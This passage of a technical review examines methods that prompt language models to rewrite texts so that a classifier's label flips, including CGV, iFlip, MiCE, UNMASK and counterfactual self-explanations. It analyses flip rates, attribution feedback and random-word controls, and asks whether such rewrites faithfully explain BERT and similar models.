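With Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, CGV was the best method for flipping labels but produced the least useful training data. A likely reason is that CGV keeps the smallest edit that changes BERT's prediction, and some very small edits change it only because BERT makes a mistake. Such a rewrite still explains BERT, but it adds a wrongly labeled example to the training data. CGG doesn't select for BERT's mistakes in this way. This explanation doesn't fit Llama-2, where CGV did as well as CGG, or explain why CGGV, which also selects the smallest edit, did well.

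### Why the word list lowered the flip rate on SNLI

One possibility is that the generators ignored the list. To check, Nguyen and colleagues measured the modification rate, the share of important words that are missing from the rewrite. If $W$ is the list, then

$$\text{modification rate} = \frac{|\{w \in W : w \notin x'\}|}{|W|}$$

The rewrite with the chatting man scores 75% because "lying" is the only listed word that remains. The modification rate is a simple measure of adherence. It measures whether listed words were removed, but doesn't account for what replaced them or what else changed.

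On SNLI, CGG raised the modification rate to between 70% and 75%, so the generators mostly changed the important words as instructed. But the extra changes helped only Llama-2 flip labels.

In the failed rewrites that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the problem is how the generator changed the important words. It replaced them with synonyms or deleted them. Both count as modifications, but either can leave the relation between the two sentences unchanged.

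Another explanation is that the list contains the wrong words. Nguyen and colleagues point out that changing the words behind the current prediction won't necessarily change the prediction. In the SNLI pair, "cellphone" is at the top of the list, but the hypothesis doesn't mention a phone, so replacing the word shouldn't affect whether the premise entails the hypothesis. BERT's score may be sensitive to "cellphone", as saliency indicates, but a fluent replacement wouldn't necessarily produce "neutral".

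The word that would flip the label may not be in the text. Ross and colleagues showed this with RACE, the multiple-choice reading test. They added "It is interesting to note that" just before the sentence containing the correct answer in some training passages, then trained a classifier on the altered data. Its accuracy was 84%, the same as that of a classifier trained without the phrase. MiCE inserted part of the phrase in 17.2% of its edits, which revealed that the classifier relied on it. Attribution scores for a passage without the phrase could not have revealed this, because they cover only words that are present.

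Replacing saliency with SHAP changed no flip rate on IMDB by more than two points, but it lowered every flip rate on SNLI by 10 to 12 points. CGG with Llama-3.1, for example, fell from 40% to 28% on SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues describe the results with the two methods as similar, which is true only on IMDB. The edits were slightly smaller with SHAP, which could account for part of the drop on SNLI. Still, the list clearly influenced what the generators wrote on SNLI, and both versions did more harm than good with Llama-3.1.

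None of this fully explains why the list cost five points without checking and 11 points with it. If each candidate flips the label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With five candidates, Llama-3.1's 45% without a list would become 95%, and its 40% with a list would become 92%, narrowing the gap to about three points. The actual results, 84% and 73%, are lower and further apart. Some sentence pairs are probably hard to flip however often the generator tries, which would lower both figures. The list may also make the candidates more alike, because it directs every attempt to the same few words. If "cellphone" and "beard" are the wrong words to change, five attempts at changing them aren't much better than one. Measuring how much the candidates differ with and without the list would test this.

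### What a high flip rate can't distinguish

Although the IMDB results look excellent, they don't show that the generators explained BERT, because a generator can often flip an accurate classifier's label just by knowing how people write hostile and favorable reviews, as with FIZLE. Nguyen and colleagues call this parametric knowledge, meaning what a language model stored in its weights during training.

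Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the words a reader would. Ross and colleagues used MiCE to explain an IMDB classifier that was 95.9% accurate and found that it relied heavily on numerical ratings. In one review, MiCE changed "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction became negative although the text was still full of praise. Across the smallest edits, ratings such as "10/10" and "8/10" were among the tokens that MiCE removed most disproportionately when the target prediction was negative.

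Two toy classifiers both label the review "Outstanding acting. 7/10" positive, but one uses only the adjective and the other uses only the rating.

| Rewrite | Adjective classifier | Rating classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Dreadful acting. 2/10" | negative | negative |
| "Dreadful acting. 7/10" | negative | positive |
| "Outstanding acting. 2/10" | positive | negative |

A generator prompted for a negative review will probably write the version in the top row, because people who hate the acting don't usually give a film 7/10. Both classifiers change their label, so the flip rate is 100% for each. A reader who sees the rewrite would reasonably conclude that "outstanding" was the reason in both cases, which is wrong for the rating classifier. The other two rewrites would distinguish the classifiers, but they are odd reviews, so a generator that follows the patterns of normal reviews is unlikely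 to write them.

CGV has the same problem. Its check usefully confirms that the chosen rewrite changes the prediction, but all the candidates may come from the generator's general knowledge. The classifier affects only which one the user receives. If every candidate changes both the adjective and the rating, choosing the shortest won't separate their effects.

### A classifier with reversed labels

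Nguyen and colleagues built a classifier that contradicts ordinary usage, to separate the generator's knowledge from the classifier's reasoning. They swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels in the IMDB training data but not in the test data, then trained a logistic regression model on the result. It gave 83% of the test reviews the opposite of their true label (17% accuracy).

The prompts were meant to help the generator adapt to the reversed labels. In one prompt, which seems to come from this test, the worked example changes "Long, boring, blasphemous" to "Long, fascinating, soulful" for the target label "Negative". The generator then receives the hostile review of the horror film, labeled "Positive", and must make it "Negative", which under the reversed labels means writing a favorable review.

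The next table compares IMDB flip rates for the accurate BERT model and the reversed classifier. The last column gives the reversed classifier's modification rate.

| Generator | Method | Flip rate, BERT | Flip rate, reversed | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | CGG | 86% | 16% | 33% |
| | CGV | 94% | 44% | 21% |
| | CGGV | 97% | 38% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 | CGG | 94% | 28% | 47% |
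| | CGV | 99% | 76% | 19% |
| | CGGV | 100% | 46% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CGG | 97% | 38% | 53% |
| | CGV | 99% | 79% | 19% |
| | CGGV | 99% | 54% | 49% |

CGG lost 59 to 70 percentage points, and CGV lost 20 to 50. The paper reports these changes relative to the original rate, so Llama-3.1's fall from 94% to 28% appears as −0.70. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on parametric knowledge and don't faithfully follow the classifier.

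The modification rates support this conclusion. With Llama-3.1, CGG removed 47% of the important words and flipped 28% of labels, while CGV removed 19% and flipped 76%. CGG may have changed many of the important words in the wrong direction. If the generator interprets "Negative" in its usual sense, it can replace "dull" with "atrocious", which follows the instruction to change the word but does not push the reversed classifier towards a different label.

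Nguyen and colleagues also write that edit distance got worse, but it did so in only four of the nine combinations. CGV's edits got smaller with all three generators.

The comparison changes the type of classifier as well as the labels, and a logistic regression model and BERT may need different amounts of editing before their predictions change. A second logistic regression model, trained on the correct labels, would have shown how much of the drop came from reversing the labels. The reversal probably explains most of the drop for CGG because that drop is so large, but the smaller drops for CGV are harder to interpret.

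A bigger problem with using this test to measure faithfulness is that it mainly measures whether the generator can accept an unusual meaning for "positive" and "negative". The reversed classifier probably relies on much the same words as an ordinary one, such as "terrible" and "fascinating", and only its label names differ. A generator that ignored the label names and turned every hostile review into a favorable one, and vice versa, would flip most of the 83% of reviews that the classifier mislabels, even without knowing which words the classifier uses. A generator that always took the label names literally would flip almost none of them.

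A low score still shows that the generator often followed its own understanding of the labels even when the prompt contained evidence against it. But CGV's 76% and 79% aren't good evidence that those rewrites reflect how the classifier makes its predictions, especially since CGV had several attempts at each review. A classifier that relied on ratings would be a harder test, because reversing the sentiment of the prose wouldn't be enough to flip its prediction.

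### Removing a suspected cue

Removing a suspicious feature while keeping the true label the same can also show whether a classifier relies on that feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. A language model proposes superficial patterns and writes each as a short program, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or a similar word. After statistical filtering, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation between the sentences is unchanged.

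For example, changing "The man is not awake" to "The man is asleep" removes the negation but keeps the meaning. The measure is the change in the classifier's probability for the label $y_k$ that goes with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x)$$

Removing the negation words lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average. Removing overlap in wording between the two sentences lowered its probability for "entailment" by as much as 15 points. A classifier that used only the meaning should hardly react to either edit. Because these probabilities can change without the label flipping, they can reveal a partial reliance on wording that a flip rate would miss.

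They can also distinguish classifiers trained on the same data. BERT reliably used nine of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, while RoBERTa used six. Neither passed the test for the pattern most strongly correlated with a label, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A word can therefore be a good predictor in the training data without the classifier depending on it.

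On film reviews, the same procedure found no reliance on any of the 13 groups of sentiment words it tested, although the attribution methods usually rank such words highly. The results can differ because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. A positive review that lost "brilliant" was still positive because of its other wording, so BERT's prediction barely changed. The test is designed to find cues that are separate from the true label, and sentiment words are tied to that label.

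The procedure can detect only patterns that a short program can recognize, which would include a rating like "7/10" but not a general tone. When a text contains several of these patterns, the generator removes them together by default, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. The edits also depend on a language model's judgment of meaning, though 94 of the 100 accepted edits in an audit kept the correct label.

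## iFlip: attribution as feedback, tested against random words

In CGV, the classifier's prediction for one candidate doesn't affect how the generator writes the next. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe iFlip, a method that returns each failed rewrite to the generator with feedback. The feedback can be a list of important words. Wang and colleagues also tried lists of random words and of the least important words, a control that the FIZLE and FitCF experiments lacked.

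### The loop and its feedback

Let $f$ be the classifier, $L$ the generator, $y$ the original label, $y'$ the target label and $b_k$ the feedback in round $k$. The loop works as follows:

1. The generator writes a first candidate from the text and the two labels: $x'_0 = L(x, y, y')$.
2. The classifier labels the candidate. If the label is $y'$, the loop stops and returns the candidate.
3. Otherwise, a script prepares feedback, and the generator tries again with the original and the failed candidate in front of it: $x'_k = L(x, x'_{k-1}, y, y', b_k)$.
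4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a candidate succeeds or five rounds of refinement have passed.

The first prompt resembles FIZLE's naive prompt but adds a short hint about the task. It contains no important words, so attribution can affect only the texts whose first rewrite failed.

The simplest feedback is confidence, the classifier's probability for the label it currently predicts. If BERT still labels a rewrite "business", for example, the generator is given the probability of that label, such as 95% or 55%, but no information about which words are responsible.

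Attribution feedback lists the ten highest-scoring words, or the top tenth of the words if the text has more than 100. Wang and colleagues used SHAP, LIME, AttnLRP and Gradient × Input, the form of gradient saliency that multiplies a word's gradient by its embedding. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues describe this product in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the toy classifier for "a slow but brilliant film", "brilliant" gets 0.6, and deleting it lowers the score by the same amount, from 0.8 to 0.2. The estimate is much rougher in a deep network.

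AttnLRP, from Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For an ordinary linear layer with weights $w_{ji}$, inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_j$, the share $R_i$ of input $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

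where the tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron's value of 4 came from inputs that contributed 3 and 1, and its own share is 0.8, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. Achtibat and colleagues added rules for the attention layers of transformers, which older versions of the method handled badly. The calculation costs about as much as one backward pass. They also found Gradient × Input noisy on large transformers, so the two methods should differ a good deal in quality.

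The third kind of feedback is a written critique. The generator analyses its own failed rewrite and suggests changes, then applies them in response to a second prompt. A combined version supplies the confidence, the SHAP words and the critique.

The wording of the attribution prompt matters here, but the paper shows only part of it. The appendix prints only the version for a text that already has the target label. That version lists "key words influencing this prediction" and asks for smaller edits that keep the new label. A failed rewrite must have needed a different prompt, and the paper doesn't show whether that prompt told the generator to change the listed words or only mentioned them.

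### Comparison with other prompted methods

The explained models were BERT classifiers for IMDb, AG News and SNLI, and Wang and colleagues also used BERT to evaluate the rewrites. For SNLI, they ran separate tests in which the generator edited only the premise or only the hypothesis. They compared iFlip with CGG, FIZLE's naive prompt and Causal What-Ifs. In Causal What-Ifs, a method by Yash Narendra and Niladri Chatterjee, a language model repeatedly reviews and revises its own rewrite without external feedback. It keeps revising after a rewrite succeeds, to look for a smaller edit.

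Each cell gives the flip rate in percent and then the embedding similarity to the original.

| Generator | Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | CGG | 88.5 / 0.84 | 51.0 / 0.38 | 16.9 / 0.88 | 25.3 / 0.95 |
| | FIZLE, naive | 58.5 / 0.58 | 30.8 / 0.58 | 30.5 / 0.73 | 40.4 / 0.88 |
| | Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 / 0.80 | 40.0 / 0.61 | 41.3 / 0.85 | 48.7 / 0.91 |
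| | iFlip, SHAP words | 96.8 / 0.81 | 80.2 / 0.49 | 58.7 / 0.85 | 76.0 / 0.87 |
| | iFlip, critique | 98.4 / 0.82 | 73.5 / 0.52 | 63.8 / 0.88 | 77.0 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | CGG | 86.3 / 0.88 | 36.4 / 0.70 | 20.0 / 0.88 | 28.3 / 0.94 |
| | FIZLE, naive | 68.4 / 0.90 | 16.4 / 0.86 | 45.4 / 0.90 | 52.4 / 0.92 |
| | Causal What-Ifs | 84.8 / 0.82 | 43.6 / 0.57 | 48.2 / 0.84 | 51.8 / 0.92 |
| | iFlip, SHAP words | 99.4 / 0.86 | 73.6 / 0.52 | 45.2 / 0.88 | 58.6 / 0.87 |
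| | iFlip, critique | 98.0 / 0.88 | 73.2 / 0.54 | 59.6 / 0.90 | 75.4 / 0.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | CGG | 88.7 / 0.87 | 52.6 / 0.69 | 30.7 / 0.85 | 27.1 / 0.94 |
| | FIZLE, naive | 92.4 / 0.87 | 41.6 / 0.71 | 40.2 / 0.90 | 53.4 / 0.93 |
| | Causal What-Ifs | 92.2 / 0.79 | 63.6 / 0.46 | 37.2 / 0.82 | 42.0 / 0.90 |
| | iFlip, SHAP words | 99.6 / 0.88 | 86.0 / 0.48 | 52.2 / 0.74 | 60.6 / 0.83 |
| | iFlip, critique | 99.6 / 0.90 | 90.0 / 0.53 | 56.6 / 0.82 | 68.0 / 0.86 |

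Wang and colleagues report that iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to the three baselines, while similarity fell by an average of 4.95%. The fall was much larger on AG News, where mean similarity was 0.62 for the baselines and 0.50 for iFlip. Similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.87 for SNLI hypotheses, hardly changed for premises, and rose slightly on IMDb.

Rewriting can remove much of a story's content, as in one AG News example. The original reports that the mining company Gold Fields won an appeal against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover by a rival. In the version that BERT finally labeled "world", Gold Fields "wins global appeal to address international concerns", with no mention of the takeover, the price or the rival.

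CGG and FIZLE get only one attempt per text, so the comparison is rather uneven. CGV would have been a fairer baseline, since it also uses the classifier to check several candidates. iFlip also doesn't always perform best. With Qwen3-32B on SNLI premises, it did worse than Causal What-Ifs with all four attribution lists, and worse than FIZLE's single attempt with three of them. When RoBERTa was the explained model and Llama-3.3-70B the generator, FIZLE flipped 75.9% of labels on premises, compared with 66.5% to 73.0% for the versions of iFlip that Wang and colleagues tested.

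Attribution was the least effective kind of feedback. Averaged over the three generators and four tasks, flip rates were 73.1% to 74.5% with the word lists, 75.8% with confidence (a single number), 77.8% with a critique and 78.2% with all three combined.

The critiques may have helped for reasons mostly unrelated to naming particular words. When Wang and colleagues, using Qwen3-32B, asked for critiques with less specific suggestions about wording, the average flip rate rose from 76.6% to 78.4%. Asking for shorter critiques lowered it to 64.3%, with almost all of the drop on SNLI. With OLMo2-7B, critiques also took 1.3 to 5.7 times as long as confidence feedback.

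### Stopping at the first success

When Wang and colleagues let OLMo2-7B continue for the full number of rounds, it often spoiled rewrites that had already worked. These are the flip rates with and without the rule that stops the loop at the first success:

| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP words, with stopping | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
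| SHAP words, without stopping | 85.9% | 60.0% | 34.0% | 54.3% |
| Confidence, with stopping | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Confidence, without stopping | 67.7% | 50.7% | 34.0% | 56.0% |

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the generator had to write a hypothesis that contradicts it. Its second attempt, about a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, worked. The third added that another man was making designs on dirt ground outside, and BERT's prediction went back to "neutral". Two more rounds made the sentence longer but did not fix it.

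In another example, the generator returned the same premise five times, but BERT's label alternated between "neutral" and "contradiction". Wang and colleagues describe this as instability near the decision boundary. But a fixed classifier gives identical inputs the same label, so either the versions must have differed in a way the printed table doesn't show, or something else in the test must have changed between rounds.

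Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. For critiques, Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original text falls faster after the fourth round, and they suggest three or four rounds for users who want to stay close to it.

### The user study

Three people rated rewrites of ten AG News items on scales from 1 to 6. The iFlip version used critiques, not attribution.

| Method | Completeness | Overall satisfaction | Feasibility |
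|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip, critique | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The preference for iFlip is large, and three language models that rated the same rewrites also preferred it. But the ratings cover only ten news items, and the questions favour thorough rewriting. Completeness, for instance, meant whether the text contained enough information to support its new label. iFlip's rewrite of an item about a corporate tax bill added quantum computing, biotechnology, NASA, Google and MIT. That makes a convincing technology story, but the ratings don't measure whether a reader learns why BERT had labelled the original "business".

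### Random words in place of important ones

For the control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the loop and changed only the feedback. They gave the model no feedback, random words, or the words each attribution method ranked lowest. OLMo2-7B was the only generator. The averages in the last column are unweighted.

| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
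| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important, SHAP | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Least important, AttnLRP | 98.0% | 77.6% | 56.2% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Least important, Gradient × Input | 96.8% | 75.8% | 59.3% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Least important, LIME | 96.8% | 72.5% | 55.6% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Most important, SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
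| Most important, AttnLRP | 97.8% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Most important, Gradient × Input | 97.6% | 77.3% | 62.4% | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Most important, LIME | 96.8% | 73.0% | 55.8% | 73.6% | 74.8% |

Random words averaged higher than any of the attribution lists, and they did better than the most important words in 11 of the 16 individual comparisons. With SHAP, even the least important words did slightly better on average than the most important ones.

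The most important words achieved a higher flip rate than the least important in nine comparisons, a lower rate in six and the same rate in one, although Wang and colleagues call the advantage consistent. They report a mean gain of 1.09% in flip rate and 11.02% fewer edits. The flip-rate gain is relative, and amounts to about three-quarters of a percentage point. They describe the gains from random words as modest, but the average gain of 5.2 points over no feedback is larger than the gain from any attribution list.

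The 11% reduction in edits would be a benefit consistent with MiCE, where attribution also mostly made edits smaller. But it doesn't appear in the similarity scores, the paper's stated measure of minimality. Mean similarity was 0.757 with the most important words, 0.758 with the least important and 0.759 with random words. The paper doesn't explain how it counts edits, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

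These results don't establish that random words are better. Most of the flip rates are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 texts per task. With that many independent texts, the standard error of a difference between two rows is up to about three points for a single task and a little over one point for the four-task average. The generator also sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which allows a lot of variation, so running the same prompts again would give somewhat different rates. The average gap of 1.1 points between random words and Gradient × Input could easily be due to chance. The improvement from no feedback to random words is probably not due to chance, though it comes almost entirely from SNLI premises and AG News.

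The tasks also differ in how well they can test the lists. On IMDb, OLMo2-7B needed an average of 0.13 rounds of refinement, so most reviews flipped before the generator received any feedback. On SNLI, the texts are so short that the lists overlap. For example, the premise "A woman sweeping in front of a ladder on a busy street" has 12 words, so its ten most important and ten least important words must have at least eight in common. If the list covers only the edited sentence, a seven-word hypothesis would produce the same list every time.

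AG News is the clearest test of the four. One typical item has 28 words, so a random list of ten would share three or four with the ten most important. Random words flipped 79.4% of AG News labels, compared with an average of 76.8% for the most important words and 75.7% for the least important. These differences are small too, and the paper doesn't repeat the test with a larger generator, which might follow a list more closely.

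Trying again and checking the result clearly helped OLMo2-7B. FIZLE's naive prompt averaged 40.1% over the four tasks, while iFlip without feedback averaged 74.8%. Adding the SHAP words raised iFlip's average by 3.1 points. The two methods' first prompts differ, so the extra attempts don't account for all of the 35-point gap between them, but that gap is far larger than any gain from the word lists.

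It's still odd that a random list helps at all. Perhaps it adds variety. If the script draws new words each round, the prompt changes and the generator may be less likely to repeat its last failure. An attribution list might change less between similar rewrites and so keep directing the generator to the same places. The paper doesn't test this, but one could do so by giving the generator an irrelevant sentence instead of a list.

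One result does favour attribution. Wang and colleagues trained new classifiers on IMDb reviews plus OLMo2-7B's rewrites, then tested them on counterfactual reviews written by people. Accuracy was 90.1% to 90.9% with rewrites guided by the four attribution methods, but only 71.1% with confidence and 72.0% with critiques. With Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites, however, accuracy was about 91% for every kind of feedback. A single bad training run could produce a gap like the one seen with OLMo2-7B, and Wang and colleagues did not train a classifier on rewrites guided by random words.

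### Important words from a different classifier

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the important words have to come from the classifier whose label the rewrite is meant to flip. They had Llama-3.3-70B write counterfactuals for RoBERTa using words that SHAP identified as important to BERT. The next table gives the share of rewrites that changed RoBERTa's label.

| Source of the words | Classifier that stops the loop | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
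|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 100.0% | 88.5% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 100.0% | 90.5% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT | BERT | 94.4% | 79.4% | 65.2% | 67.8% |

Words supplied by BERT worked as well as RoBERTa's own, with averages of 85.3% and 84.1% respectively. When BERT was also used to check the rewrites and determine when to stop, the average fell to 76.7%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the source of the feedback has little effect on transfer. This could be because BERT and RoBERTa, which are closely related and had learned the same tasks, rely on mostly the same words, so a list from either describes both well. Or the list may influence the generator so little that a wrong one does no harm. The transfer test can't separate these explanations, but the results with random words, which don't describe any classifier, favour the second, at least for OLMo2-7B.

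### How the generators used the lists

Wang and colleagues suggest that attribution feedback did poorly because generators don't limit their edits to the important words and often rephrase whole sentences. They support this with examples but don't report how many edits changed the listed words.

In one SNLI example with AttnLRP feedback words, the premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot with an arm in the air, and the hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this." BERT labeled the pair a contradiction, and the generator had to edit the premise to make it neutral. In the first round, it added a look of intense concentration and a bustling city outside the studio window. Later rounds moved the ballerina to a packed theatre, a park at sunrise and finally a crowded beach with skyscrapers in the distance, but BERT's label never changed. In those later rounds, the generator was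 replacing the entire scene rather than making targeted edits to the feedback words, whichever those were.

In another pair, the premise describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside." The target label was "contradiction". The first rewrite put the girl inside, which a reader would accept as a contradiction, but BERT returned "neutral". Two rounds later the generator produced nearly the same sentence. When it wrote that the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", BERT changed its label to "entailment". The flip rate counts any change of label, so this would count as a success. The generator's edits made sense from the start, and the failures were due to BERT, which evidently doesn't use the contrast between indoors and outdoors as a reader would.

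This behaviour is less surprising if language models can imitate how human annotators write counterfactuals, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed when they designed FIZLE. An annotator who has to make a premise contradict "The girl is outside" will put the girl indoors, whatever the list contains. If iFlip's generators work in much the same way, the list adds little.

There is often more than one way to flip a label, so a generator can also succeed without changing the words that matter most, and a poor list of words doesn't hinder it much. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 IMDB reviews where both had changed the classifier's prediction. On average, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, although the two sets of edits were similar in size.

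### Why a mask binds and a prompt doesn't

Attribution had a much clearer effect in MiCE, where replacing gradient-chosen masks with random ones led to larger edits on IMDB and fewer flips on RACE. The edits on RACE also grew, from 33.1% to 44.0% of the words. On a third task, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the edits grew from 26.1% to 37.8%, and the flip rate fell from 99.2% to 96.8%.

Ross and colleagues describe this as a change to the first stage of MiCE, in which the editor learns to fill gaps. They don't say whether the later search for edits also used random masks. If it didn't, the result shows that gradients help train the editor, but not that they help choose where to edit. Bhan and colleagues' ablation of TIGTEC tests the choice of where to edit more directly, and random importance scores roughly doubled the share of tokens changed.

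The earlier toy classifier $B$ shows how masks differ from prompts. It relies mostly on the word "film" and gives "a slow but brilliant film" a score of 0.8. If attribution chooses the mask, the editor receives "a slow but brilliant ___" and can write only in the gap. Any word other than "film" lowers the score to 0.4 and flips the label. If a random mask covers "but" instead, filling the gap can't flip the label, so the search has to mask more of the sentence until it reaches "film", which makes the edit larger.

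A prompted generator would probably write "a slow but tedious film" whether the list contained "film" or "but", and that text doesn't flip $B$'s label. The two lists would then have the same flip rate, just as important and random words had very nearly the same flip rate with OLMo2-7B.

A mask prevents any change outside the selected words. Listing those words in a prompt only changes how likely different rewrites are, and the effect may be small. Stricter wording can strengthen it, as CGG's prompt did on SNLI, but the generator can still choose poor replacements and change any of the other words.

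## When the model explains its own predictions

Most of the generators so far had to explain a separate classifier, and their only information about it came from labels, word lists or other feedback. But a language model can classify text too, and a user can then ask it for a counterfactual to its own prediction. The same model then predicts the label, generates the counterfactual and checks whether the label has changed. This self-check is the right procedure here because the model's own label has to change, whereas it was a problem for ZeroCF because the generator's answer didn't show whether BERT's label had changed.

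This arrangement also fixes a problem with FIZLE, whose generator gets the same prompt for any two classifiers that return the same label. When a model explains itself, the weights that produced the label also produce the explanation. However, the model writes the explanation in a separate step, and it may draw on its general knowledge of how people write hostile reviews instead of whatever determined the label. A language model that relied mostly on "film", like the earlier toy classifier $B$, might still change "brilliant". To write a small edit that flips its label, a model has to locate its decision boundary, the border between the texts it labels one way and those it labels the other.

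### Ten models and three prompts

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested four LLaMA-3 and six Qwen2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The other used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, with the labels reduced to entailment or no entailment. In both datasets, people had marked the words that justify the correct label.

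Each model classifies a text, edits it to reverse the label, and then classifies the edited text. Kalyvas and colleagues varied the editing step. The baseline prompt contains the text and its label and asks for a minimal edit. In the chat-history version, the model writes the edit in the same conversation as its classification. In the rationale-guided version, which follows FIZLE's guided prompt, the model lists the words that caused the label and then changes as few of them as possible.

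For film reviews, the baseline and rationale-guided prompts refer to "the classifier" without mentioning that the model itself was that classifier. Only the chat-history version makes this apparent. These are the flip rates in percent:

| Model | Reviews: baseline | Reviews: chat history | Reviews: rationale first | e-SNLI: baseline | e-SNLI: chat history | e-SNLI: rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
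| LLaMA 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
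| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Model size matters far more to the flip rate than the prompt does. The rank correlation between size and flip rate is 0.87, and in a regression each doubling in size goes with a rise of about 12 percentage points. That rise is an average, and the gains shrink as models get larger. With the baseline prompt on reviews, Qwen rose from 21.6% to 64.8% between 3B and 7B, but only from 92.0% to 94.0% between 32B and 72B. A second regression in the paper fits this pattern better. In it, each doubling in size roughly doubles the odds of a flip, which would raise a flip rate of 50% to 67%, but a rate of 90% only to 95%.

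Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may just be better classifiers and writers. With the baseline prompt, LLaMA 1B's rewrites of reviews had an edit distance of about 0.5 but changed its label only 3% of the time, so it may have been giving nearly every review the same label. A large model that turns a hostile review into a clearly favorable one will change its own label, and probably other competent classifiers' labels too. Having each model classify the others' rewrites would have helped separate these explanations.

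### Edits on human-marked evidence

Kalyvas and colleagues also introduce Evidence-Supported Modification Precision (ESMP), which measures how many of the edits fall on words that people marked as evidence. A script aligns the original with the rewrite and counts the replacements, deletions and insertions. Edits inside a marked passage are true positives ($TP$), and all others are false positives ($FP$):

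$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Suppose people marked only "brilliant" in "a slow but brilliant film". The rewrite "a slow but tedious film" has one edit, on the marked word, so its ESMP is 1. "A dull and tedious film" has three edits, only one of them on the marked word, so it scores 1/3. ESMP falls when the generator also changes unmarked words, whereas the modification rate measures only the share of listed words that the generator removed.

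ESMP rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78). Averaged over the three prompts, it went from 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.59 for the largest on reviews, and from 0.34 to 0.50 on e-SNLI. Even for the largest models, roughly half of the edits fell outside the marked evidence. These scores are hard to judge because random edits would score about as high as the share of the text that people marked, which the paper doesn't report.

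ESMP measures agreement with people, not what the model relied on. If a model relied on "film", changing only that word would be the right explanation but would score 0. The marks also justify the correct label, so they are a poor guide to why a model made a wrong prediction. In the paper's e-SNLI example, the model wrongly accepts that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field, and evidence for the correct label can't explain that mistake.

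### Naming the words first

The paper's main conclusion about prompting is that asking for a rationale first makes the edits smaller and closer to human evidence, but less likely to flip the model's own prediction. The averages over all 20 combinations of model and task support only the first part:

| Measure | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 62% | 65% | 63% |
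| Edit distance | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| ESMP | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

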